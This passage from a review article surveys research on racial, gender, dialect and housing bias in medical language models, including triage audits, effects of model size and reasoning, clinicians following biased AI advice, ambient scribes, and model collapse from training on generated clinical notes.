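Size had no consistent effect. The larger MedGemma models shifted far more than the small one, while OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS model shifted slightly less than the smaller one. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model shifted more than the 7-billion one on the hospital cases but less on a second set of 245 textbook-style cases. Medical training had no consistent effect either, since MedLLaMA2 was among the most stable models and MedGemma was among the least stable.

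Random variation between runs cannot explain these rates. The team ran the same 352 cases five times, and seven of the ten models gave identical answers every time. One of the seven, the 120-billion-weight GPT-OSS model, changed more than half of its answers when the team added a line about race or language. Two other models gave the same answer in all five runs for about 98% and 99% of cases. The tenth, a version of MedGemma without instruction training, did so for only 3.7%, so the team left it out of the bias tests.

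However, a shift does not necessarily show a difference between groups, because any extra line might change a model's answer. The unmodified 7-billion-weight Qwen model shifted in 15.9% of cases labelled White and 19.0% of those labelled Black. Among cases labelled White, 8.8% moved towards less urgency and 7.1% towards more, compared with 10.5% and 8.5% of those labelled Black. The net shift towards less urgency was almost the same for both groups.

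Housing did affect the same model's urgency ratings. When the line described the child's housing as stable, the model lowered the urgency in 18.2% of cases and raised it in 0.6%. When the line mentioned unstable housing or homelessness, it lowered the urgency in 2.6% and raised it in 15.6%. This favours homeless children, but the prompt included an instruction to ignore housing.

### Why the small fine-tuned model did best

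Across all the details, the fine-tuned Qwen model shifted in 5.3% of cases and its unmodified version in 16.0%. Averaging the published rates for each detail gives about 6% and 20%, so the overall figures may weight the details differently. Either way, the fine-tuned model shifted about a third as often. Some of the audit's totals for other models are harder to reconcile with its breakdown, so those models' exact rates are less certain.

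A model could score well on this test by ignoring every added line. Aljohani and colleagues checked for this by adding facts that should raise the urgency. When they added that the child was having a seizure, the fine-tuned model raised the urgency in 100% of cases and the unmodified one in 85.8%. For severe pain, the figures were 89.8% and 63.9%. The fine-tuned model had therefore become better at telling relevant facts from irrelevant ones. The audit reports no such check for the other models, so MedLLaMA2's low shift rate might only mean that it tends to repeat the same level.

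The fine-tuning used about 117,000 cases with urgency levels that nurses had assigned. This probably taught the model which parts of a record matter for triage, but it could also have taught it the nurses' biases. The test would miss those biases if they already affected the rating without the extra line. Some irrelevant details still had an effect. The fine-tuned model lowered the urgency in 10.5% of cases when the line mentioned a busy night or weekend, compared with 6.5% when it mentioned a normal weekday. The second set of cases may be a weaker check than it seems, because the fine-tuning data also included 245 textbook-style cases, possibly the same ones.

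An earlier paper, *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, had a similar result. It tested how well models identified problems with things like work or transport in sentences from patients' records. Adding a patient's race or gender changed the answer in 14.3% of sentence pairs for small fine-tuned models and 21.5% for ChatGPT. For a narrow task with good training examples, fine-tuning a small model may therefore reduce unwanted sensitivity to race and gender more than choosing a bigger one.

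### An earlier comparison of eight models

Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support*, had already questioned whether larger or medical models are fairer. They varied the patient's race and gender in cases about pain treatment, nurses' judgements of patients, and referrals and scans. They tested eight models, from Gemma, with 7 billion weights, to GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has not published.

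On the pain cases, Palmyra-Med, a medical model with 20 billion weights, favoured Hispanic women in one of five types of pain. Meditron, with 70 billion weights, was less likely to recommend medication for Hispanic women in three of the types. GPT-4 favoured Hispanic women for pain after surgery. The other two tasks showed no significant differences in any model.

This is weak evidence about size, because no two of the models were different sizes of the same family. The findings on pain are also weak, because comparing every pair of groups across five types of pain and eight models takes hundreds of tests, and some would be significant by chance. The choice of model mattered much more than the patient's identity. Google's PaLM-2 withheld pain medication from over 70% of patients after surgery, while GPT-4 withheld it from 2%.

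### Larger versions of the same family

Ngo and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of size by asking models to guess patients' sex from their social histories. They scored how far the guesses were from "uncertain", up to a maximum of 3. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights scored 2.25, and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights scored 1.65. Two Qwen models, with 7 and 72 billion weights, had similar scores but relied on different details. Smaller models were generally more confident in their guesses.

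Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, found the opposite pattern when they changed the age or sex in medical exam questions. They measured the spread between a model's highest and lowest accuracy across the original and edited versions. Going from the 7-billion to the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 raised accuracy from 54% to 68% but widened the spread from 15 to 30 points. Some of this variation could be sensible, since age and sex can affect a diagnosis. However, the larger model changed only 6% of its answers on average across all the edits that were supposed to matter, which is hard to reconcile with a 30-point spread. Part of the spread may come from comparing different sets of questions.

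A larger model may be more accurate for everyone and still leave the gap between patients unchanged. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a separate AI model retell 1,000 exam cases in three ways: as a clinician would, as a patient under financial strain, and as a patient who talks about family and tradition and uses bodily metaphors. Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion weights then answered the questions. Average accuracy was 63.5% for the clinical version and 54.6% and 53.1% for the two patient versions. In one case, a patient with a form of dementia says "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", but 8 of 11 models chose a disease defined by visual hallucinations.

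Larger models were more accurate (a correlation of 0.51 with size), but the gap between the clinical and patient versions was no smaller (−0.06). With only twelve models, the true correlation between size and the gap could plausibly lie between about −0.6 and 0.5, so size may still have a moderate benefit. The patient versions were also more than twice as long as the clinical one and added details, so they are an imperfect test of wording alone. Changing the input helped far more than size did. The gap halved when each model first rewrote the patient's story as a clinical note and then answered from that note.

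### Dialect: less open prejudice, more hidden prejudice

The best-known result on size and racial bias comes from outside medicine. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, gave models tweets in African American English and in standard American English, many of them matched for meaning. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They measured how likely each model was to describe the speaker with words such as "lazy" or "intelligent", and also asked models directly about African Americans.

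*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* covered 12 models, including four sizes of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa and four of T5. Models within each of these families differed only in size. Larger models predicted the dialect's text better and expressed less negative views when a prompt mentioned African Americans, but they linked the dialect with negative traits more strongly than smaller models did. Judging by the sample sizes in the version published in *Nature*, the group of largest models appears to have contained only one model, from outside the three families. That group's results may therefore reflect different training as well as size.

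Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. The later model described African Americans much more positively, but its responses to the dialect did not change significantly. Human raters can easily penalise an openly racist sentence, but a slightly less favourable description of someone who writes "I be so happy" is hard to notice in a single reply.

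These models are now several generations old. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, DeepSeek-V3 and a small model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series with the matched tweets in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. The models still rated tweets in African American English as less intelligent, less polite and more aggressive. The gap generally grew when a model was given both tweets together, though not for all the Llama versions tested.

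In the newer study, naming the dialect in the prompt made the gap larger, whereas in the 2024 study models were more positive when race was explicit. These results do not directly conflict, because naming a dialect is different from naming a racial group. The newer study did not compare model sizes within a family, so it shows that dialect prejudice persists but not whether it still grows with size. Neither study tested models on medical advice.

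### Newer generations

*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the team's earlier test of social and demographic labels on 500 emergency cases and found that GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o. GPT-5 recommended a mental health assessment in 100% of cases with certain LGBTQIA+ labels, compared with about 41% to 73% for similar groups with GPT-4o. It also assigned higher urgency but less advanced testing to several marginalised groups. The cases were the same for every label, so this is good evidence that the labels affect GPT-5's answers. The study cannot show which difference between the two models made the results worse.

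The choice of test can reverse the apparent trend. Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared versions of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o dated a month apart, using *AMQA*, an earlier version of the FairMedQA exam questions.

| Type of question and groups compared | Accuracy gap, GPT-4 Turbo | Accuracy gap, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Only the label changed, men and women | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Only the label changed, White and Black patients | 1.1 points | 4.2 points |
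| Background written to provoke bias, men and women | 16.9 points | 14.1 points |
| Background written to provoke bias, White and Black patients | 20.1 points | 18.7 points |

GPT-4o looks worse on the first kind of question and slightly better on the second. GPT-4.1 was the least biased of five other models on the provocative questions, but its accuracy still differed by more than 10 points between privileged and unprivileged groups. These gaps are larger than ordinary cases would produce, because the software revised any background that failed to change another model's answer.

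Very easy tests have the opposite problem. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found almost perfect fairness scores for nearly all the models it tested, but its questions were not designed to reveal bias, so the scores cannot show whether one generation of models is fairer than another. Gemini 2.5 Pro even lost points for mentioning a patient's African descent where this was clinically appropriate.

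Newer models can still rely heavily on stereotypes when they lack evidence. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*, the student Siddharth Vohra asked models to interpret medical images without supplying any. Asked about a chest X-ray, GPT-5 named sarcoidosis for about 77% of young Black patients. Outside medicine, *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* tested which of two faces a model judged more competent. The choice matched the expected bias in 87.8% of trials for GPT-4o, 94.3% for GPT-5 and 95.7% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

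### Longer reasoning

Reasoning is the easiest of the four changes to test, because many models let the user turn it on or off. Young and Matthews tested several models both ways in their pain audit, but the models showed so little bias in either mode that the audit could not establish whether reasoning removes it.

In the 2024 comparison of eight models, asking for step-by-step explanations reduced differences in pain treatment on average, but increased them for GPT-4 on chronic cancer pain. Part of the average reduction may come from models giving medication to nearly everyone. With these prompts, Gemma refused it less than 0.2% of the time, which left almost no room for a gap. In the experiment with patients' own words, step-by-step reasoning made the models more accurate but did not significantly narrow the gap in any of the 11 models compared.

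Studies outside medicine disagree on whether reasoning reduces bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports large reductions in stereotyped associations for GPT and Claude models, but small and non-significant ones for Gemini and Llama. *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (2025) found that reasoning models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts but often relied more on stereotypes when a question lacked the information needed to answer it. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that the length of the reasoning predicts bias poorly.

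The written reasoning may also have little to do with the answer. Xu and colleagues changed clinically meaningful words in exam questions, such as "acute" to "chronic". In 72.9% of cases, the reasoning did not mention the new word and the answer stayed the same. Deliberately damaging the reasoning barely changed accuracy. If a model has effectively chosen its answer before it writes an explanation, a longer explanation will not remove a bias from that choice. These findings apply mainly to the study's models of 7 to 14 billion weights, because the commercial models' reasoning text was unavailable.

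### Should scale help?

The evidence so far does not support the argument that larger models reflect more accurately who gets each disease. Among the models trained on the Pile, the larger ones were no closer to real disease rates, and *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* found no improvement over GPT-4 in invented patients. Greater accuracy may also hide bias. *Beyond Accuracy* points out that stereotyped assumptions can appear in an explanation even when the final answer is unchanged.

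Larger models are not always better at ignoring race or income when told to, although better instruction-following should help. In the triage audit, the GPT-OSS model with 120 billion weights did much worse at this than several models with 7 billion or fewer. In the study of patients' own words, telling models to ignore the way a patient spoke narrowed the gap by only 14%, mostly by lowering accuracy on the clinical version.

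The argument is strongest for rare diseases. Even without reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about four times as accurate on ultra-rare diseases as the best small open model. The models come from different developers, so size may not explain the whole difference, but a larger model should be better at recalling rare facts.

However, a larger model may fit skewed text more closely. This would increase bias only if the smaller model had understated the skew, and would reduce bias if the smaller model had exaggerated it. The dialect results fit the first case, but on gender, the larger models trained on the Pile matched their corpus less closely than the smaller ones did. Scarce text could also limit the benefit of size. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major corpora, and that the models that score answers during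 post-training tend to rate other varieties of English higher.

Larger models may also learn more shortcuts, and they relied more than smaller models on the endings of invented drug names. GPT-5's tendency to diagnose sarcoidosis in young Black patients is similar, because it relies on a real difference in risk without evidence from the patient.

| Type of bias | Comparison | Direction | Strength of evidence |
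|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong mix of invented patients | GPT-4 and later reasoning models | No improvement | Moderate; developers and prompts differ |
| Disease rates by race and sex | Pythia and Mamba by size | No improvement | Moderate; at most 12 billion weights |
| Triage changed by irrelevant details | Open models by size | Mixed | Moderate; one audit |
| Triage changed by irrelevant details | Qwen before and after triage training | Large improvement | Fairly strong for this task |
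| Unequal pain treatment | 17 models, some with reasoning on and off | Little bias in any | Strong for pain ratings, weaker for opioids |
| Unneeded mental health referrals | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Worse | Moderate; one research group |
| Lower accuracy for patients' own words | 12 open models by size | No clear change | Moderate; few models |
| Guessing sex from social history | Llama and Qwen by size | Better in Llama, little change in Qwen | Weak; two pairs |
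| Hidden prejudice about dialect | Older models by size | Worse | Moderate; outdated and not medical |
| Open prejudice about race | Older models by size | Better | Moderate; outdated and not medical |
| Poor knowledge of ultra-rare diseases | Small open models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Better | Moderate; different families |

### The frontier models still to be tested

None of these comparisons includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models as of December 2026. The commercial models in the pain audit included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are smaller, cheaper models from the same three companies. The most advanced OpenAI model in the medical comparisons here is GPT-5, which is now a generation behind.

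The older results are a poor guide to how the new models will behave, because the direction of change has varied so much between tasks. Researchers could test the new models and their predecessors on the published triage, eating-disorder and pain cases, with reasoning on and off where possible. Each case would need repeated runs and a version with an added line unrelated to the patient, to separate a reaction to identity from a reaction to any added text.

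## What happens when clinicians and records take up the output

A biased answer from a language model harms a patient only if someone acts on it or it enters the patient's record. In experiments, clinicians often followed wrong or biased advice, especially when it was worded as an instruction. Generated notes may also become training text for later models. In experiments, training on such notes made rare findings disappear, although keeping real records in the training text limited the damage.

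Suppose a model wrongly recommends a weak painkiller for 30% of Black patients and 20% of White patients. If clinicians correct half of these mistakes in both groups, 15% of Black patients and 10% of White patients still get the wrong drug, and the gap halves. But clinicians may correct only a third of the mistakes about Black patients if those mistakes match their own expectations. Then 20% of Black patients and 10% of White patients get the wrong drug, and the gap is as large as it was in the model's output.

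### Police or medical help

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis line, each about a man in a mental-health emergency. Participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The team told them to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The summaries randomly varied in whether the man was African American or White, and in whether they mentioned that he was Muslim.

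One group of participants decided without advice. The others saw advice from GPT-2, which the team had fine-tuned either to treat the men equally or to suggest calling the police more often for African American and Muslim men. About 2,000 short example sentences were enough to create that bias. The advice was either a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or only a flag for risk of violence.

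The table gives the odds of calling the police for each group of men, divided by the odds for White men or for men whose religion the summary did not mention.

| Participants and man in crisis | No advice | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African American man | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim man | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, African American man | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
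| Non-experts, Muslim man | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the differences in the middle column are statistically significant. If clinicians called the police for 30% of White men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 40% of African American men. Clinical experience did little to protect against this bias.

The case for flags is less certain than the table suggests, because the gap between 1.54 and 1.12 could be due to chance. The evidence on how closely clinicians followed the advice is clearer. A biased recommendation to call the police multiplied their odds of doing so by 2.8, while a biased flag had no detectable effect. But clinicians also followed good advice less closely when it came as a flag. The unbiased model's recommendations multiplied the odds by 2.7 and its flags by only 1.6.

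The summaries stated race, which may have made participants alert to bias, so the unbiased decisions in the first column may not reflect decisions on a real call. The team also deliberately made the model strongly biased. The experiment shows that clinicians can adopt a model's bias, but not how much a current medical model would influence them.

### Helpful advice and wrong advice

Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, tested advice that did not vary with the patient. Fifty American physicians watched a video of an actor describing symptoms of possible heart disease. Half saw a White man and half a Black woman, both using the same script. The physicians answered four questions about urgency, risk and treatment, then consulted GPT-4 and could change their answers.

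After physicians saw GPT-4's advice, their average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the White man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman. The gains were almost identical, so the initial gap in favour of the Black woman remained. This suggests that equally good advice can help both patients equally. It does not show that physicians would resist biased advice, because GPT-4 gave none. With one case and 25 physicians per patient, the trial could also have missed a moderate difference between the gains. No group reconsidered its answers without GPT-4, so a second look may account for part of the improvement.

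A model's advice may also get worse over time. When the team repeated the prompts in May 2024, GPT-4 sometimes recommended a stress test within days instead of correctly sending the patient to the emergency department.

Physicians can follow wrong advice from a language model even after training in AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six cases after completing a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the rest, and the difference after adjustment was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 28 points per case.

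Experience seems to help clinicians somewhat when AI suggestions are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

A warning beside the advice can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians saw suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Some also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light based on three other models' ratings of each suggestion. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The planted errors in these trials were unrelated to race or sex, and a traffic light like this might miss a stereotype that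 all the models share. In the eating-disorder study, for example, all ten models diagnosed depression more often in Black patients.

### The same person summarised as a man and as a woman

A summary contains no recommendation that a clinician could reject. Someone who uses it to avoid reading a long record is also unlikely to notice what it leaves out.

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took 617 descriptions of older people's needs from a London local authority's records. Llama 3 made a copy of each with the person's gender swapped, and software checked that the two versions otherwise matched. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths. Two of the models, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, were released in 2024, and the other two in 2019.

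Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender differences. Gemma's summaries of men contained about 5% more terms for physical health and 8% more for mental health than its summaries of women. The word "complex" appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women, and "disabled" appeared 18 times for men and once for women. Gemma's summary of one man's record described a hospital admission after a fall and treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19". Its summary of the female version of the same record mentioned only "subsequent health complications".

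Gemma rarely invented these details for men. Rickman found only 18 medical terms in all the summaries from the four models that were not in the original record. Gemma's main fault was therefore leaving out women's problems or describing them vaguely. Councils allocate care according to need, so a vaguer summary could lead to a woman getting less care, but no social worker made a decision from these summaries.

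Llama 3 may have done well partly because it had also tidied the wording of every record before the test. Even so, the contrast with Gemma means that a care service cannot assume one model is fair because another of similar size and age is.

### Note-writing tools in live use

Many clinics now use ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, compared 66,297 sections of these drafts with the versions that clinicians signed at the University of California, Irvine. They searched both versions for 251 terms that can stigmatise a patient. At least one term appeared in 21.4% of the drafted sections and 24.0% of the signed ones. Clinicians removed every listed term from 2,371 sections but added terms to 4,074 sections that had none.

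The percentages overstate the amount of stigma, because about a third of the matches in the drafts were the word "control", which doctors also use for blood pressure, and "failure" matches heart failure. The individual edits are more informative. Clinicians added "apparently" 853 times and "refused" 109 times, so human review adds biased wording as well as filtering it out. Zhou and colleagues did not compare patients by race, sex or age, so the study cannot show whose notes became worse.

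This wording can affect another model without retraining. Huang and colleagues gave models stigmatising notes and found that the wording influenced treatment choices far more than the patient's stated identity did. Phrases that cast doubt on the patient had the largest effect. If a clinician adds "apparently" to a note, a model that reads the note at the next visit may recommend less care.

Language is the clearest source of unequal quality so far. *Ambient scribe in general practice* found no differences by patients' age, background or education, but summaries were worse when patients switched between languages. Rabotin (2026) found that scribes carried interpreters' mistakes into the notes in simulated English and Spanish visits. Speech recognition can also add errors. A commentary on nursing scribes, *Beyond Time Saved*, cites a test in American home care in which all four speech-recognition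 systems did significantly worse for Black patients than White patients.

Access to the tools may also be uneven. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* covers 10,344 emergency visits, of which 18.2% involved an AI scribe. Patients in the visits with a scribe had a median age of 38, compared with 41 in the visits without one.

Clinicians do not adopt everything that a model writes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used before sending them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a live trial of a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. Some doctors received the chatbot's output and others did not, and a classifier could not reliably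 distinguish the two groups' notes, which suggests that the doctors did not simply copy the output. An overall result like this could still hide an effect on one group of patients.

None of these results from live use compares treatment or health outcomes between patient groups. The triage audits that found the models' ratings shifted with race or housing used stored cases, and no nurse acted on the ratings. This evidence therefore does not show whether these tools widen or narrow gaps in actual care.

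### When generated notes become training text

A note that a model drafts today may become training data in a few years. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 31.5% for the share of American hospitals that had deployed generative AI by 2024.

Rare findings disappear first if models learn only from generated text. Suppose 1 in 1,000 real X-ray reports mentions a certain finding, and a model that has learned this rate exactly writes 1,000 new reports. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the finding, in which case the next model cannot learn it. A finding mentioned in 1 of every 10 reports would be practically certain to survive. Post-training and low temperatures speed up the loss because they push output towards typical text.

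In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained indiscriminately on generated text first lose rare events and later produce narrow, uniform output, a process researchers call model collapse (*Context Collapse*, 2026). Theoretical work described in *SynthSentry* (2026) suggests that collapse removes the rarest patterns instead of weakening all patterns equally.

He and colleagues tested the process on medical text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 216,307 real chest X-ray reports and had it write the same number of new ones. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-2 on the generated reports alone, and repeated this until the fourth generation after the original. The reports' vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200. Masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sample the team checked, while common findings such as pneumonia still did. With so many reports, chance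 alone would rarely remove a finding, so most of the loss probably came from the models' tendency to write typical text.

Using real patient data as input did not prevent the decline. In another experiment, models were trained on 9,781 real chest X-rays paired only with generated reports. The share of unique reports fell from 96.2% to 0.9%, and the share that gave false reassurance about a serious abnormality rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The diagnostic figures need caution because the paper reports both that detection of collapsed lungs fell from 82% to 30% and that it rose from 34.2% to 95.2%.

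Model collapse can also change the mix of patients in a model's output. When image generators were trained on X-rays they had generated, the share of images showing men rose from 53% to about 70% in four generations.

### How much human text limits the loss

He and colleagues then mixed real reports into each generation's training data. They measured the effect by calculating perplexity on real reports. Perplexity is e raised to the model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The original model scored about 5.4.

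| Training data for each generation | Perplexity on real reports, fourth generation |
|---|---|
| Generated reports only | 211.5 |
| Generated reports only, in growing numbers | 346.6 |
| 25% real reports | 8.2 |
| 50% real reports | 6.8 |
| 75% real reports | 6.2 |

Using 25% real text prevented most of the damage on this measure, while adding more generated text made the damage worse. Variety was harder to preserve. With 25% real reports, the model's reports still used only 43 different words, or 93 when the team also filtered the training data for quality. He and colleagues conclude that at least 50% to 75% of the data may need to be real, though they expect the threshold to differ between settings.

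The share of generated text also mattered most in experiments on general text. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, trained chains of GPT-2 models and found that mixing text from several models helped slightly when all the training text was generated, but not when half of it was real. So a hospital system that buys AI scribes from several companies should not expect that variety to protect its records.

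Estimates of how much generated text in the training data is harmful vary widely. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that even 0.1% can stop a model from improving as its training data grows, but also an objection that many predictions of catastrophe rely on unrealistic training. Both can be right, because a model can stop improving without collapsing. The medical experiments are close to a worst case, because real hospitals keep their old records, clinicians edit drafts and write new notes, and a scribe's draft starts from a real conversation. None of these experiments detected collapse in a medical model that hospitals use.

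To keep enough human-written text in future training data, developers must be able to identify it. He et al. therefore want hospitals to label generated text permanently in the record. But human-written text also contains older faults, including missed diagnoses and unequal descriptions of patients. Developers who keep it to preserve rare findings will still need to correct those faults.
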